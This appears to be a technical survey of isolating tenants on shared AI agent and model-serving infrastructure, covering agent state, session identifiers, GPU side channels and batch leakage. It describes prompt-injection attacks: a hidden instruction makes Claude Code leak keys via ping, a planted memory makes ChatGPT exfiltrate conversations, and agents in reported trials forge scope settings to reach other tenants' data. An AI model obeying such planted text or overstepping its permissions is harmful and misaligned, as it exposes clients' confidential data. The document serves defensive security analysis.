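The provider can now list every resource that more than one domain uses. Pirch and colleagues divide an agent's state into two groups. Persistent state includes its instructions, installed tools, credentials and permissions, while ephemeral state includes queued tasks, conversation histories, tool outputs and logs. The word "ephemeral" can mislead, because this state may contain confidential text and the agent may copy it into long-term memory. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) adds items that few people would call memory, such as scheduled triggers, half-completed purchases, and messages or payments that the agent has already sent.

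The provider can also check for omissions by going through the agent's interfaces one by one. *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety* (Jing, Hu and colleagues, 2026) lists five interfaces, which connect the agent to users, tools, the execution environment, other agents and outside content.

For the two law firms, the inventory might look like this:

| Shared resource | State it holds | Can the provider partition it? | Can the provider clear it? | What remains |
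|---|---|---|---|---|
| Processor cores | Traces of recent code in small caches and predictors | Yes, with separate cores for each firm | Only partly on x86 and Arm | Channels outside the core |
| Last-level cache and memory bus | Recently used data; the bus holds nothing afterwards | The cache, yes; bandwidth, only roughly | The cache, yes; the bus has nothing to clear | Delays when both firms use memory at once |
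| GPU | The model, KV cache and working data | Yes, with a GPU each; partly, with hardware slices | Its memory, yes | Anything that the slices still share |
| Batch | Requests in progress | Yes, with separate batches | There is nothing to clear after the pass | Queueing, if the batches take turns on one GPU |
| Prefix cache | Results from processing recent documents | Yes, with separate entries and quotas | Yes, if the provider finds every copy | Load on shared storage |
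| Sandboxes | Files, running programs, credentials | Yes, with one for each session | Yes, by destroying them | The shared host, and any service the code can call |
| Session logs | Prompts, documents, tool results | Yes, by firm and session identifier | After the retention period | Requests that carry the wrong identifier |
| Document index and agent memory | Passages, summaries, preferences | Yes, with separate stores | Only by making the agent forget | Summaries of deleted documents |
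| Tool accounts | Access tokens, permissions, scheduled jobs | Yes, with separate accounts | Tokens, yes; sent messages, no | Records in outside services |
| Operator's logs and bills | Extracts of text, times, amounts | Yes, with access rules | When record-keeping duties allow | Staff and reports that cover both firms |

"Yes" means that a method exists, but a particular service may not use it. For example, a search of the document index ranks passages by relevance, regardless of who may read them. *Securing the Agent* (2026) added server-side permission checks to the search. In its tests, the checks eliminated leakage between tenants and made each search about 19 milliseconds slower.

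The operating-system recipe suits hardware domains because they are few, run one at a time on a core, and leave behind only state that nobody needs. Hardware also enforces their boundaries, and the hardware contract specifies which state matters. Sessions differ on all these points, but some of the differences matter less than they appear to.

### More sessions than partitions

Even a modern last-level cache may have only 64 colours, and a busy service can easily have more sessions than that. In 2025, AWS allowed up to 500 sessions for a single browser tool (*Session management*). AWS may spread these over many machines, so the limit doesn't tell us how many share a cache.

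The shortage only matters if every session needs its own partition. If the provider divides the hardware by firm, the two law firms need two partitions, however many sessions they open. A provider with thousands of small customers can't give each one a permanent share of one machine, but it can limit how many tenants use a machine at a time, which leaves some capacity idle.

### Sessions that run at the same time

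The seL4 kernel clears a core's state when the core switches domains, but a model server that runs several tenants' requests in one batch has no equivalent switch at which to clear state.

Agent programs may also serve several users at once. *Sema Code* (2026) describes a coding agent that can run many instances inside one process, each with its own event bus, state manager, tool orchestrator and tenant settings. Because the process switches constantly between users, it uses a feature of Node.js, a JavaScript platform, to attach the right resources to each chain of operations. This should keep one user's conversation history out of another's prompt. But it creates no barrier in memory, so malicious code that gets into the process could try to read every user's data.

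Sandboxes are easier because they end. When a session finishes, AWS terminates its microVM and clears the memory. But two microVMs can run on the same host at the same time, so the provider also has to partition whatever they share.

### State that outlives the session

A kernel can clear a cache because losing the contents only causes a delay. But agents keep much of their state on purpose. Ding and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant that remembers a project's conventions for weeks. A provider that cleared this memory after every session would remove a feature that customers want.

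Even deliberate deletion may be incomplete, because a record's contents can survive in a summary the agent wrote from it. Ding and colleagues reviewed 435 works on persistent agents and found that researchers had focused more on accumulating and retrieving state than on governing it or giving it up. The provider can make deletion easier by partitioning storage in advance. If each legal matter has its own store, and the agent writes summaries of that matter nowhere else, the provider can delete the whole store when the matter closes.

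An agent's state also leaves the machine. *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (2026) observes that an agent's task spans several tools and outside systems, and that the agent can keep its identity while its process restarts or moves. No hardware contract covers outside systems such as email servers and websites, and even a careful operator may miss a path to them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes one such path in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent needed human approval to run many commands that could send data to unknown addresses, but not to run *ping*, which checks whether another machine is reachable. An attacker could hide an instruction in a code file telling the agent to read secret keys and then ping a domain name that contained them. When the computer tried to look up that name, it sent the keys to the attacker's server.

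On a chip, the microreset can clear circuits by default, including overlooked ones, but nobody can reset the outside world this way. The closest equivalent is to block all outgoing connections except those to approved services, though each approved service can still relay information.

### Boundaries made of identifiers

A processor checks every memory access, regardless of what the program does. But a session boundary is usually an identifier, which gives no protection on code paths where the software fails to check it. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* describes its session key as "a routing selector, not an authorization token".

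AgentCore works similarly. When a customer's server calls an agent, it supplies a session ID, and AgentCore checks the ID's format but not whether it belongs to the user behind the request, according to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*. Suppose the provider's server calls AgentCore under one AWS identity for both law firms. If the server accepts session IDs from users' browsers, someone at the target's firm who obtains an ID from the bidder's firm can enter that session. The virtual machines are still isolated from each other, but the request has gone to the wrong one. AWS advises customers to derive the ID from the logged-in user on the server, and to use a separate AWS identity for each user or tenant where security needs are high.

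A correct permission check may still let data pass between tenants if the model chooses the tenant identifier. For example, a contractor might review documents for both firms under one account. While the contractor's agent is working for the target's firm, it reads a document containing an instruction to look up the bidder's maximum price. The agent calls the search tool and names the bidder's firm as the tenant. The server confirms that the contractor may read that firm's documents and returns the price.

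Baig and colleagues measured this problem in 373 trials with eight model configurations. In one arm, the tools accepted a tenant identifier and the server validated it correctly. In 41 trials, the researchers gave the agent a plausible pretext for reading another tenant's data. The agent tried to do so in 26 of them, and the server returned the data every time. The researchers then removed the identifier from the tools. The agent got around this in 12 of 56 trials by forging the scope setting that the server now relied on, which the agent could rewrite. Their remedy is to take the scope only from a signed credential.

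The tools must also apply the scope consistently. With *n* tools and *m* tables of tenant data, programmers can forget a filter in up to *n × m* places, and an omission silently returns other tenants' rows. Baig and colleagues describe two designs. The stronger one puts the filter in the database and denies the application access to the unfiltered tables, so a query that bypasses the filter fails. The weaker one routes all queries through a single module of the application, and a query that bypasses it exposes every tenant's data. The deployment they measured used the weaker design.

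Filtering can also slow queries. One way of writing the filter prevented the database from using its index and made queries 57 times slower. Writing the query differently restored the speed wherever the tenant column had an index.

Even the best version of this design can only limit an agent to what its credential allows. If the contractor's credential covers both firms, a hijacked agent can still reach both, because Baig and colleagues' security goal doesn't restrict which of the permitted tenants an agent may act for. To prevent this, the provider would have to issue the contractor a separate credential for each firm or each matter.

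### Text that triggers actions

An agent in a confidential domain can leak secrets after reading a public document, because the document may contain instructions to send them out. Policies designed only to keep secrets usually let public information into a confidential domain, since reading it doesn't by itself reveal what the reader knows. *AgentKernel* (2026) points out that an instruction planted in a tool's reply is well-formed data and breaks no rule about system calls.

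*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses an attack on ChatGPT's Mac app in which a single malicious document or website planted an instruction in the app's long-term memory. From then on, the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server by hiding them in the web address of an invisible image.

Ordinary programs have a similar weakness when a bug lets an attacker's data run as code. Processors can reduce the danger by marking areas of memory as non-executable. Pirch and colleagues conclude that language models have no robust equivalent, and agents often need to follow instructions they encounter during a task, such as a new tool's description.

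The provider can still restrict what happens next. Bhattarai and Vu trace the danger to three conditions occurring together: the agent reads untrusted text, has access to private data and can act on the outside world. A document agent needs the first two because its job is to compare the other side's drafts with its client's instructions. The third is the easiest to remove, for example by blocking outgoing messages until a person or a fixed rule has approved them. Isolation between sessions therefore depends on controlling what enters and leaves each session, as well as keeping the sessions apart.

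### Isolation missing from four agent systems

Pirch and colleagues compared agents with operating systems, treating the language model as an untrusted user, the agent program as the kernel, the tools as system calls and the model's context as memory. They then looked for nine standard operating-system protections in OpenClaw and three related systems: IronClaw, which emphasises security; Nanobot, a minimal version; and NemoClaw, NVIDIA's wrapper that runs OpenClaw inside a container.

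All four systems put trusted and untrusted data in one shared context, where the output of one tool can influence the next, and none had process isolation. To test the consequences, the researchers installed each system in a virtual machine, restored a clean snapshot before every attack, and monitored the machine's kernel to see what the agent did. They tried each of 16 attacks up to three times.

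In the most direct test of separation between users, one user gave the agent a secret and another asked for it. This attack succeeded on all four systems. All 16 attacks worked on OpenClaw, while seven worked on IronClaw and another four didn't apply to it.

The NemoClaw results show that a container can protect the host without isolating the users and tools inside it from one another. NemoClaw's container stopped four of the five attacks aimed at the host and the agent's own files. All five attacks on the isolation between users and between tools succeeded, because the users and tools shared that container.

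The main tests used an open-weight Qwen model. Switching to GPT-5.5, a more capable model, gave only partial protection. IronClaw still retrieved the other user's secret but returned it redacted, while OpenClaw disclosed it.

OpenClaw's maintainers would dispute what the cross-user result means. They support use by one operator or one team whose members trust each other, and they advise anyone serving hostile users to run a separate copy for each. By default, an agent running outside a sandbox can read every other session's transcript, and the maintainers don't classify this as a vulnerability. Pirch and colleagues used recommended settings wherever possible because they think software should be secure without expert configuration. Their result is therefore strong evidence against serving several tenants from one default installation. It reveals little about hosted services such as AgentCore,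 which the study didn't test.

### The case for ordinary process isolation

Several researchers propose new operating systems for agents, but Ke (2026) argues in *Quine* that agent frameworks waste effort rebuilding what operating systems already provide. Quine runs each agent as an ordinary process. The kernel gives it an identity, the command line supplies its instructions, and standard input supplies the material to work on. The processor keeps agents out of each other's memory, and the kernel can limit even a hostile agent's resources and privileges.

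This answers the objection that many sessions run inside one program, as in Sema Code, because the kernel now separates them. It also answers much of the objection about identifiers, at least for data in memory, because no programmer has to remember a check. But processes share the filesystem by default, so the operator has to give each agent its own view of it or run the agents as different users. *Run the agent. Keep your files* describes jai, a small Linux sandbox from Stanford with a strict mode that runs the agent as a separate unprivileged user. It recommends a container or virtual machine for strong isolation between tenants.

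OpenClaw applies the same principle to whole tenants. Each gets a "cell", a complete copy of the agent program in its own container, with its own storage, credentials and network. OpenClaw recommends stronger containers or microVMs for riskier tenants, and separate virtual or physical machines for hostile ones. If the two law firms had separate cells, asking one firm's agent for the other's secret would fail because the agent could not access the other firm's files. State that agents deliberately keep would also stay within the firm, though not necessarily within one legal matter.

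Ordinary isolation doesn't resolve the other objections. Separate processes can still leak through a processor's caches, which is why seL4 needed time protection. The language model also runs outside the process, on a server that Quine's process boundary doesn't cover. *Towards an Agent Operating System* (2026) describes an agent as an isolated container together with a model session, tool credentials, a context and memory. The server may still keep a prefix cache and batch requests from different tenants, even though Ke calls the model stateless because every request includes the full context.

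Planted instructions remain a problem too. Quine puts the agent's instructions in the system prompt and announces its input in a separate user message, which Ke says may reduce some manipulation but doesn't guarantee security. A sandbox controls which data an agent can reach, but the bidder's agent needs the bidder's maximum price to do its work. If instructions planted in the other side's contract lead the agent to put that price in an email, the process boundary won't prevent the leak.

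## Dividing and clearing a shared GPU

A language model does most of its computing on a GPU, which has its own memory, caches and scheduler. Di Pietro, Lombardi and Villani pointed out in *CUDA Leaks* (2013) that once a program copies data to an NVIDIA GPU, NVIDIA's driver controls access to that data instead of the operating system. Time protection on the processor therefore doesn't isolate two tenants who share a GPU, and the provider has to divide and clear the GPU separately.

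NVIDIA's H100 data-centre GPU has 132 compute units. Each has simple cores, an L1 cache and a small, fast *local memory* that programmers manage themselves. A network called the crossbar connects all the units to a shared L2 cache, which sits between them and the GPU's main memory. The host's processor gives the GPU work by launching *GPU kernels*, which are short functions unrelated to an operating system's kernel. Gu, Levine and colleagues (2026), in *Behind Bars*, counted about 19,000 launches in one run of a small language model.

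An attacker usually has to run a program on a shared GPU to exploit it. A customer who rents part of a GPU can do this, and so can an agent whose sandbox has access to one, but a customer who can only send text to a model server can't. Suppose the two law firms each run a private model over their own documents, and the provider wants to put both models on the same hardware.

### Four ways to share the hardware

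The provider has four main options, listed here from the strongest isolation to the weakest:

| Arrangement | What each tenant gets | What tenants still share | Capacity lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A whole GPU each | Every circuit on the chip | The host computer and any links between GPUs | Whatever the tenant leaves idle |
| MIG instances | Separate compute units, L2 cache and memory | The driver, the bus to the host and some control circuits | Idle time in each instance, and memory for extra copies of a model |
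| Time slices | Separate memory, and turns on all the compute units | Caches and address translations, one tenant after another | Units that a small program can't fill during its turn |
| Concurrent processes | A fraction of the cores and memory | One GPU context, the caches and the media engines | Little |

MIG (Multi-Instance GPU) divides one NVIDIA data-centre GPU into as many as seven hardware partitions, called instances. On an H100 with 80 GB of memory, the smallest instance has 10 GB, so seven of them leave 10 GB unused. A model with 7 billion parameters takes about 14 GB at two bytes per parameter, so it wouldn't fit in one of these instances. If both firms use the same model, each instance also needs its own copy of the weights, whereas a shared server needs only one. An instance also can't use compute units that are idle in another instance.

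Time-slicing is the default on NVIDIA GPUs. The scheduler runs one program for up to a few milliseconds, then another. NVIDIA's vGPU software extends this to virtual machines, giving each one a fixed part of the GPU's memory and turns on all its compute units. The virtual machines normally compete for turns, but an operator can reserve a fixed share of GPU time for each, which goes unused when a tenant has nothing to run.

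The fourth option, which NVIDIA calls Multi-Process Service (MPS), runs several programs at the same time so that one can use GPU capacity another leaves idle. The programs share a single GPU context, which is roughly equivalent to a process on an ordinary processor. Zhang, Allen and colleagues (2023), in *TunneLs for Bootlegging*, warn against using MPS between tenants, partly because one program's errors can affect the others. *Veiled Pathways* (2024) reports four further leaks that work under MPS, through the GPU memory's clock frequency and three engines that process video and images.

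### Memory that nobody cleared

Whichever option the provider chooses, it has to clear whatever passes from one tenant to the next. Di Pietro and colleagues found that two generations of NVIDIA GPU, Fermi and Kepler, failed to do this. Using only standard instructions, a program could read data that an earlier program had left in local memory, in main memory, or in the part of main memory that holds variables when the registers are full. The researchers used the main-memory leak to recover both the key and the unencrypted text from a publicly available GPU program for AES encryption. NVIDIA's documentation didn't specify whether the driver wiped memory after a program released it. The researchers guessed that manufacturers had skipped wiping because it takes time.

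A decade later, Sorensen and Khlaaf found the same kind of leak in other manufacturers' GPUs (*LeftoverLocals*, 2024). They tested for it with two small programs. A "writer" fills local memory with a known number, then a "listener" requests local memory, copies whatever is already there to main memory, and checks for that number. The listener can be under ten lines long and needs no special privileges.

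They also used a listener to reconstruct a chatbot's answers. The victim ran an open model with 7 billion parameters on an AMD Radeon RX 7900 XT, using llama.cpp, a popular program for running models locally. The attack had two stages:

1. Each of the model's 33 layers left some of its weights in local memory. Over one pass through the model, the listener could collect about 80 MB of weights, enough to identify the model. The attacker could then download a complete copy.
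2. To choose each token, the final layer multiplied a 128 MB table of weights by a 4 KB list of numbers. The list was small enough to fit in local memory, so the listener could copy all of it. The attacker already had the weights and could repeat the multiplication to get the token.

The stolen text had some repeated, missing and wrong words, but the answer was easy to follow. The researchers had replaced one of llama.cpp's multiplication routines with a more conventional one that kept the whole list in local memory. They believed the original routine was also vulnerable, through a more complex calculation. Containers didn't prevent the leak, because programs in separate containers still used the same GPU.

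Sorensen and Khlaaf tested 11 devices and contacted the manufacturers. On 1 February 2024, the situation was as follows:

| Manufacturer | Affected | Fixes |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | Yes | None yet; AMD was investigating |
| Apple | Yes | In the A17 and M3 chips, and apparently one older iPad; an M2 laptop still leaked |
| Qualcomm | Yes | A firmware patch for some devices |
| Imagination | Some devices, according to Google | A software release in December 2023 |
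| NVIDIA and Arm | No, according to the companies | None needed |
| Intel | No leak in the tests; Intel didn't reply | None needed on the devices tested |

NVIDIA may have escaped because researchers had already exposed similar leaks in its GPUs, Sorensen and Khlaaf suggest.

The GPU must also run each computation and the wipe of local memory that follows it as one uninterruptible step, just as seL4 finishes clearing a core before the next domain starts. Mesa, an open-source driver for AMD GPUs, already wiped local memory after each computation, but it launched a separate GPU kernel to do so, and a listener waiting in the queue could run between the two. Tenants can add their own wiping code to each GPU kernel, but much of the code that uses local memory is deep inside libraries, and a compiler may delete the wiping instructions because nothing reads the result.

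### What one time slice reveals to the next

Wiping a GPU's memory doesn't remove every trace, because the GPU also keeps recent address translations in translation lookaside buffers (TLBs). In *Exploiting TLBs in Virtualized GPUs for Cross-VM Side-Channel Attacks*, Jin, Guo and Zhang (2026) found that vGPU doesn't clear the TLBs when it switches from one virtual machine to another.

Their attack applies the fill-and-wait method that spy programs use on processor caches to the GPU's last-level TLB. The attacker's virtual machine fills the TLB with its own translations, waits while the victim takes a turn, and then checks which ones the victim displaced. On an A10 GPU, which a common cloud service uses for vGPU, a classifier trained on the displacement patterns identified with 91% accuracy which of 100 websites the victim was visiting. The victims were a web browser and a video game, so it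 is unknown how much the method would reveal about a language model.

NVIDIA could close the channel by clearing the TLBs at the end of every slice. Jin and colleagues expected this to be too slow for production use, since each program would have to rebuild its translations in every slice, but they didn't measure the slowdown. NVIDIA decided the leak was not a bug and said newer GPUs would isolate TLBs better.

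Even if the GPU cleared everything, the length of each turn would still reveal something, because a program with little to do gives up the GPU early. *TIMESLICE-SANDWICH* (Kim, Lim et al., 2026) measured turn lengths with an empty loop that runs for slightly longer than the maximum slice. The scheduler interrupts the loop once, runs the neighbour, and then resumes the loop, so the extra delay equals the length of the neighbour's turn. A classifier used a series of these delays to identify which of 20 neural networks the neighbour was training, with an average F1 score of 94.4%. (F1 combines missed and false identifications, and 100% is perfect.) The score fell to about 50% in the worst case when the amount of other work on the GPU varied a lot.

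As one remedy, Kim and colleagues suggest a form of padding that gives every tenant slices of equal, fixed length. NVIDIA replied that eliminating such channels would be hard without a significant loss of performance. For very sensitive work, it recommended MIG and confidential computing, so that untrusted programs don't share a GPU.

### What MIG divides

MIG tenants run on separate instances, each with its own compute units, crossbar ports, slices of the L2 cache, memory controllers and memory channels. Data therefore travels between an instance's compute units and its memory along a path no other instance uses. Unlike page colouring, MIG divides memory bandwidth as well as cache space.

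This part of the design appears to work. Gu and colleagues tested an H100 and confirmed that a program in one instance couldn't push another instance's data out of the L2 cache, which rules out the usual cache attacks. The known leaks use components that MIG doesn't divide, or operations that affect the whole chip.

Zhang and colleagues found one such component, the last-level TLB, in the A30 and A100, which belong to the first generation of GPUs with MIG. NVIDIA had described the entire memory system as partitioned, so the TLB should have been smaller inside an instance than on an undivided GPU. The researchers measured the same size in both cases, because all the instances share one TLB.

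They used it to send data between instances. On these GPUs, the last-level TLB has two halves. The sender signals a zero by loading pages that displace translations in one half, and a one by doing the same in the other half. The receiver repeatedly times its access to one page from each half. An access takes less than 850 clock cycles if the translation is still in the TLB and more than 1,250 if the sender has displaced it. The channel carried about 31,000 bits per second with an error rate of 0.2%. It worked at the same speed on Puzl Cloud, a commercial service, and still carried 25,000 bits per second while the sending tenant trained a neural network.

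A program that isn't deliberately sending data leaks much less through this channel. Each instance's own TLBs cover up to 64 GB of memory, so an ordinary program rarely needs the shared TLB after it has started. In a preliminary test, the researchers could still tell which of six machine-learning frameworks a neighbour was starting. *Improving Multi-Instance GPU Efficiency via Sub-Entry Sharing TLB Design* (2024) found that the shared TLB also slows programs in neighbouring instances.

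For GPUs already in use, Zhang and colleagues built a guard program that monitors the TLB for unusual activity and floods the channel with noise when it detects any. The program stopped the transmission without slowing the other tenants, but it needs its own instance. NVIDIA says it has mitigated the TLB channel in its next generation, Hopper, which includes the H100.

### Barriers that cross partitions

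Hopper GPUs have a different leak, which involves *memory barriers*, instructions that make a program's earlier memory operations finish before later ones begin. Gu and colleagues ran a nearly idle program in one H100 instance while issuing barriers in another. NVIDIA's profiling tool attributed up to 194,000 barrier operations to the nearly idle program, compared with fewer than 1,000 when the other instance was inactive. This is probably because a barrier triggers work in every instance's part of the L2 cache.

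The profiling tool normally requires privileges that a tenant wouldn't have, so the researchers looked for an effect on timing. They found that one type of load instruction took about 0.7% longer while a neighbour was launching GPU kernels, because each launch issues barriers automatically. An attacker can detect these launches by running many of the loads in parallel and timing them. As a covert channel, this carries at most about 1,570 bits per second, far less than the TLB channel.

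It is more useful against an unwilling victim, because language models launch GPU kernels constantly and in regular patterns. A classifier given three-second recordings identified which of 20 models a neighbour was running, with an F1 score of 94%. Prefill and decode also produce different patterns, and decode takes longer for longer answers. For answers of 30 to 100 tokens from one small model, GPT-Neo 1.3B, the attacker could determine the exact token count 97.4% of the time.

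In the law firms' case, the target's firm could learn which model the bidder's firm uses and the length of each answer, but not its content. The experiments assumed that the victim handled one prompt at a time. If the victim processed several in a batch, the attacker might see answers of various lengths finish but couldn't match them to prompts. Gu and colleagues argue that small instances usually handle one prompt at a time anyway, because services with many users need more hardware than a small instance provides.

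The attack also worked on an H200. On the older A30 and A100, launches don't issue barriers, so only the covert channel worked in full. A victim who rents a second instance can use it to issue random barriers that hide the real ones. Combining many short GPU kernels into a few long ones would also help, but that means rewriting code that often depends on closed libraries.

### Shared counters and a shared driver

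*PAGE404* (Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh, 2026) reported two more leaks between MIG instances, on NVIDIA's GH200. This module joins a Hopper GPU to a 72-core processor so closely that the GPU can use the processor's memory directly. To save time, the module moves data that the GPU reads often into the GPU's own memory. Hardware counters track the GPU's reads of each 2 MB region. After 256 reads of a region, the driver moves the 64 KB page that the GPU read last.

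There are only 256 counters, in eight sets of 32, and all the MIG instances share them. When a set is full, a new region takes over a counter that another region was using. A sender and a receiver in different instances can exploit this as follows:

1. The receiver reads one of its pages almost 256 times, then pauses.
2. To send a one, the sender reads enough regions of its own to take over the receiver's counter. To send a zero, it does nothing.
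3. The receiver makes the last few reads and checks whether the page has moved. If it has, the counter survived and the bit is a zero. If not, the bit is a one.
4. The receiver moves on to a fresh page, because a page that has moved can't trigger the counter again.

A region's physical address, which ordinary programs can't see, determines which set the region uses. The researchers got around this by requesting memory in 512 MB blocks, each of which contains regions for all 256 counters. The channel carried about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Using two sets at once raised the speed to 15,500 bits per second and the error rate to about 5%.

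The counters also aren't reliably cleared between programs, because the driver resets them only when a program starts on an otherwise idle GPU. The researchers had a program read a page 128 times and exit, then ran it again for another 128 reads. If any other program had kept the GPU open between the two runs, the page moved, which showed that the first count had survived. On a GPU with several tenants, another program will often be running.

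The other leak comes from the driver, which all the containers share. It handles requests to move pages one at a time, and these requests wait while it does other work, such as allocating memory for another tenant. An attacker can therefore detect a neighbour's activity by measuring how long its own pages take to move. Used as a covert channel, this method carried 8,100 bits per second, but only about half the attempts succeeded.

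This second leak revealed the length of prompts and answers. The researchers ran 20 prompts, one at a time, on Gemma 3 1B, a small model from Google. They used the delays to detect when the model finished, then estimated the number of tokens from the time taken. On data held back for testing, their estimates of the combined length of prompt and answer were off by 4.6 tokens on average. A classifier trained on the delays also identified which of 20 language models was running, with about 94% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 72% when the classifier was trained on one provider's machine and tested on another's.

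NVIDIA acknowledged the findings but didn't consider them a security issue. It said the side-channel leakage is coarse and that untrusted tenants don't share NVLink, the fast connection the GH200 uses to move pages. Nazaraliyev and colleagues answered that the attacker and victim don't need to share a physical NVLink connection, because driver activity can cause delays without one. They also proposed a more precise attack on the counters that could estimate, to within 5%, how many times a victim had read a region.

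The demonstrated side channels reveal coarse information, namely a model's identity and the length of its text. The covert channel can carry more detail because a willing sender decides what to transmit. At 8,500 bits per second, a hijacked agent with access to the GPU could send a 2,000-word memo to the neighbouring instance in about 11 seconds.

NVIDIA could divide the counters among instances in future hardware. Giving each tenant a separate driver might reduce the other leak. vGPU does this on other machines, but NVIDIA doesn't yet support it on Arm processors such as the GH200's. Even with separate drivers, the delays might reappear in the software that manages them.

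### Links between whole GPUs

Giving each tenant a whole GPU avoids the leaks described so far that depend on sharing one chip. But servers with several GPUs often connect them with NVLink so that they can work on one large model together, and that link can carry information between tenants.

*NVBleed* (Zhang, Marquez and colleagues, 2025) describes two leaks in the links between NVIDIA GPUs. The first is that two programs sending data over the same link slow each other down. A covert channel based on these delays carried about 70,000 bits per second with an error rate of 4.8%. The second is that NVIDIA's performance counters can report the total traffic on a link, including other users' traffic. The researchers used the counters to identify which of 18 applications was running on another GPU, with an F1 score of almost 98%.

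The counters leaked information even between separate virtual machines on Google Cloud, each with its own GPU. Although the link between the GPUs was unused, the researchers could identify which 3D character a victim was rendering, with an F1 score above 88%. NVIDIA had already released a driver that can block ordinary users from reading the counters, but the attacker avoided this by installing an older driver in the attacking virtual machine, which cloud providers generally allow. Because tenants can remove the restriction this way, the provider has to enforce it outside the tenant's virtual machine to keep tenants isolated.

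The experiments used P100 and V100 GPUs, which have the first two generations of NVLink, so they don't show whether newer links leak in the same way. A cautious provider would still avoid placing rival firms on linked GPUs, or would disable the link.

### What confidential computing protects

The law firms may also distrust the provider, whose administrators control the host. Confidential computing runs a customer's work in a *trusted execution environment*, a protected area of the hardware that is meant to prevent others from reading or altering data while it is in use. On a CPU, this includes encrypting the data in memory. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) describes how NVIDIA extended this protection to GPUs, starting with Hopper.

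Customers have to take much of the protection on trust. Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) note in *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* that the protection is easy to switch on and requires no changes to an application, but its proprietary components and undocumented functions make it hard for outsiders to check.

Confidential computing doesn't by itself prevent timing attacks between tenants. The attacker measures delays and never reads the protected data, so encryption doesn't stop the attack. If a customer's protected environment occupies a whole GPU, no other tenant shares the chip, but that benefit comes from how the hardware is allocated rather than from confidential computing. If two law firms send their prompts to one model server inside a single protected environment, the operator may be unable to read them, but the server still handles both firms' data together.

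NVIDIA also plans to let a protected environment occupy a single MIG instance, which its documentation says mitigates cache attacks. NVIDIA had not released the driver for this configuration when Gu, Levine and colleagues wrote *Behind Bars*, so they couldn't test their attack on it. Confidential mode disables the profiling tool they first used to find the leak, but their final attack needs only the ability to run a program and time its own memory accesses.

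## Keeping requests in the same batch independent

Dividing a GPU separates two firms that each run their own model. If they share a model instead, a single batch may contain requests from both, and clearing memory can't keep those requests apart.

Requests in the same batch stay independent only if the model's arithmetic keeps them separate. A batch enters each layer of the model as a table of numbers, called activations, with one row for each token. Most operations treat the rows separately. For example, when the server multiplies the table by the model's weights, each row of the result depends only on the same row of the input. Attention combines rows, but its mask limits it to rows from the same request. If no operation mixes rows from different requests, each user's output depends only on that user's input, which is noninterference within a batch. This fails if an operation computes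 one number from the whole table, or if space is limited and one request's rows can displace another's.

### One scale for the whole batch

Servers often *quantize* activations, which means storing them with fewer bits to save memory and time. Eight bits can represent only 256 levels, so the server has to decide what range those levels will cover. In dynamic quantization, it works out the range from the data as it arrives. The *per-tensor* version uses a single range for the whole batch:

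*scale = (max − min) / 255*,

where *max* and *min* are the largest and smallest values in any row. The server divides each value by the scale and rounds the result to a whole number. It multiplies by the scale to get an approximate value back. (It also adds an offset so that the stored numbers start at zero.)

Suppose the target's firm sends a request that produces the value 0.30. If the batch spans −1 to 1, the scale is 2/255, or about 0.0078. The value is 38.25 steps, which rounds to 38, and the server gets back 0.298. Now suppose the bidder's request contains a 9, so the batch spans −1 to 9. The scale becomes 10/255, or about 0.039. The same value is now 7.65 steps, which rounds to 8, and the server gets back 0.314. The target's firm sent the same request both times, but the bidder's data changed the result. The difference carries through later layers and changes the model's next-token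 probabilities.

Foerster, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Leak Your Data Across the Batch*, used this effect, which they call Quantamination, to recover another user's text. Their attacker has a copy of the model and uses a service that reports the log-probability of each token it returns. At each decoding step, the batch contains one token from the attacker and one from the victim. The attack goes as follows:

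1. The attacker records the log-probability that the service reports for the attacker's own next token.
2. On the private copy, the attacker runs the same step alongside a guess at the victim's token, starting with the guesses the model considers most likely.
3. The attacker accepts the first guess that reproduces the recorded number to within a millionth, then moves on to the next token.

In runs that finished within four hours, the attack recovered 99.6–100% of tokens in sequences of up to 20 tokens. But the models were tiny, with 1 million to 135 million parameters. On the largest model, 88 of 100 runs finished, and the attack needed about 985 guesses per token. On a model trained on children's stories, only 12 of 100 runs finished when the secret text came from Wikipedia.

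A real service would be harder to attack than the test setup, which used batches of two. In a larger batch, the attacker would have to fill all the remaining places with copies of one request, or cope with other users' effects on the scale. The secret text in the tests also had nothing before it, whereas a real answer follows a prompt that the attacker hasn't seen and can't easily reproduce. Real services are also noisy. When the researchers sent one prompt 20 times to a commercial provider, with random sampling supposedly off, the log-probabilities still varied.

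The leak is more useful for confirming guesses than for discovering something unknown. In a similar test on images of handwritten digits, the attacker could almost always identify the victim's image if it was on a list of candidates. If it wasn't, the attacker could name the digit only 10–16% of the time, compared with 10% by chance.

Giving each token its own scale, computed from that token's row alone, stops other requests from affecting the rounding. Per-token scales are also more accurate, and they can be faster on modern GPUs because they don't require comparing values across the whole batch. The provider can also prevent the leak by fixing the scales in advance.

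Foerster and colleagues found that vLLM's online FP8 mode, which uses an 8-bit format, used a shared scale by default, as did dynamic quantization in PyTorch and ONNX Runtime, two general machine-learning tools. SGLang, another model server, offered a shared scale as an option. According to vLLM's documentation, which still lists a per-tensor scheme, some GPUs instead use per-token scaling for the activations of linear layers because it is faster. The same setting may therefore leak on one GPU and not on another, so a provider should check what its own hardware does.

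### Competition for experts

In a *mixture-of-experts* model, each layer contains several sub-networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Mixtral-8×7B, for example, has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. Some implementations limit how many tokens an expert can process per batch, to spread the work evenly. When an expert reaches its limit, further tokens skip it, so one user's tokens can keep another user's from reaching that expert.

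Hayes, Shumailov and Yona (2024), in *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts*, changed another user's answer by filling an expert with the attacker's tokens. They added a limit of 38 tokens per expert to Mixtral and put the victim's prompt, which asked for 1+1, last in a batch of eight. The attacker controlled the other seven requests and repeatedly changed random tokens in them, keeping the changes that made the correct answer less likely. After 60 rounds, the attacker's tokens had filled one expert, the victim's token lost its place in that expert, and the model's most likely answer changed from 2 to 1. The attack failed when each expert had room for at least half the tokens in the batch.

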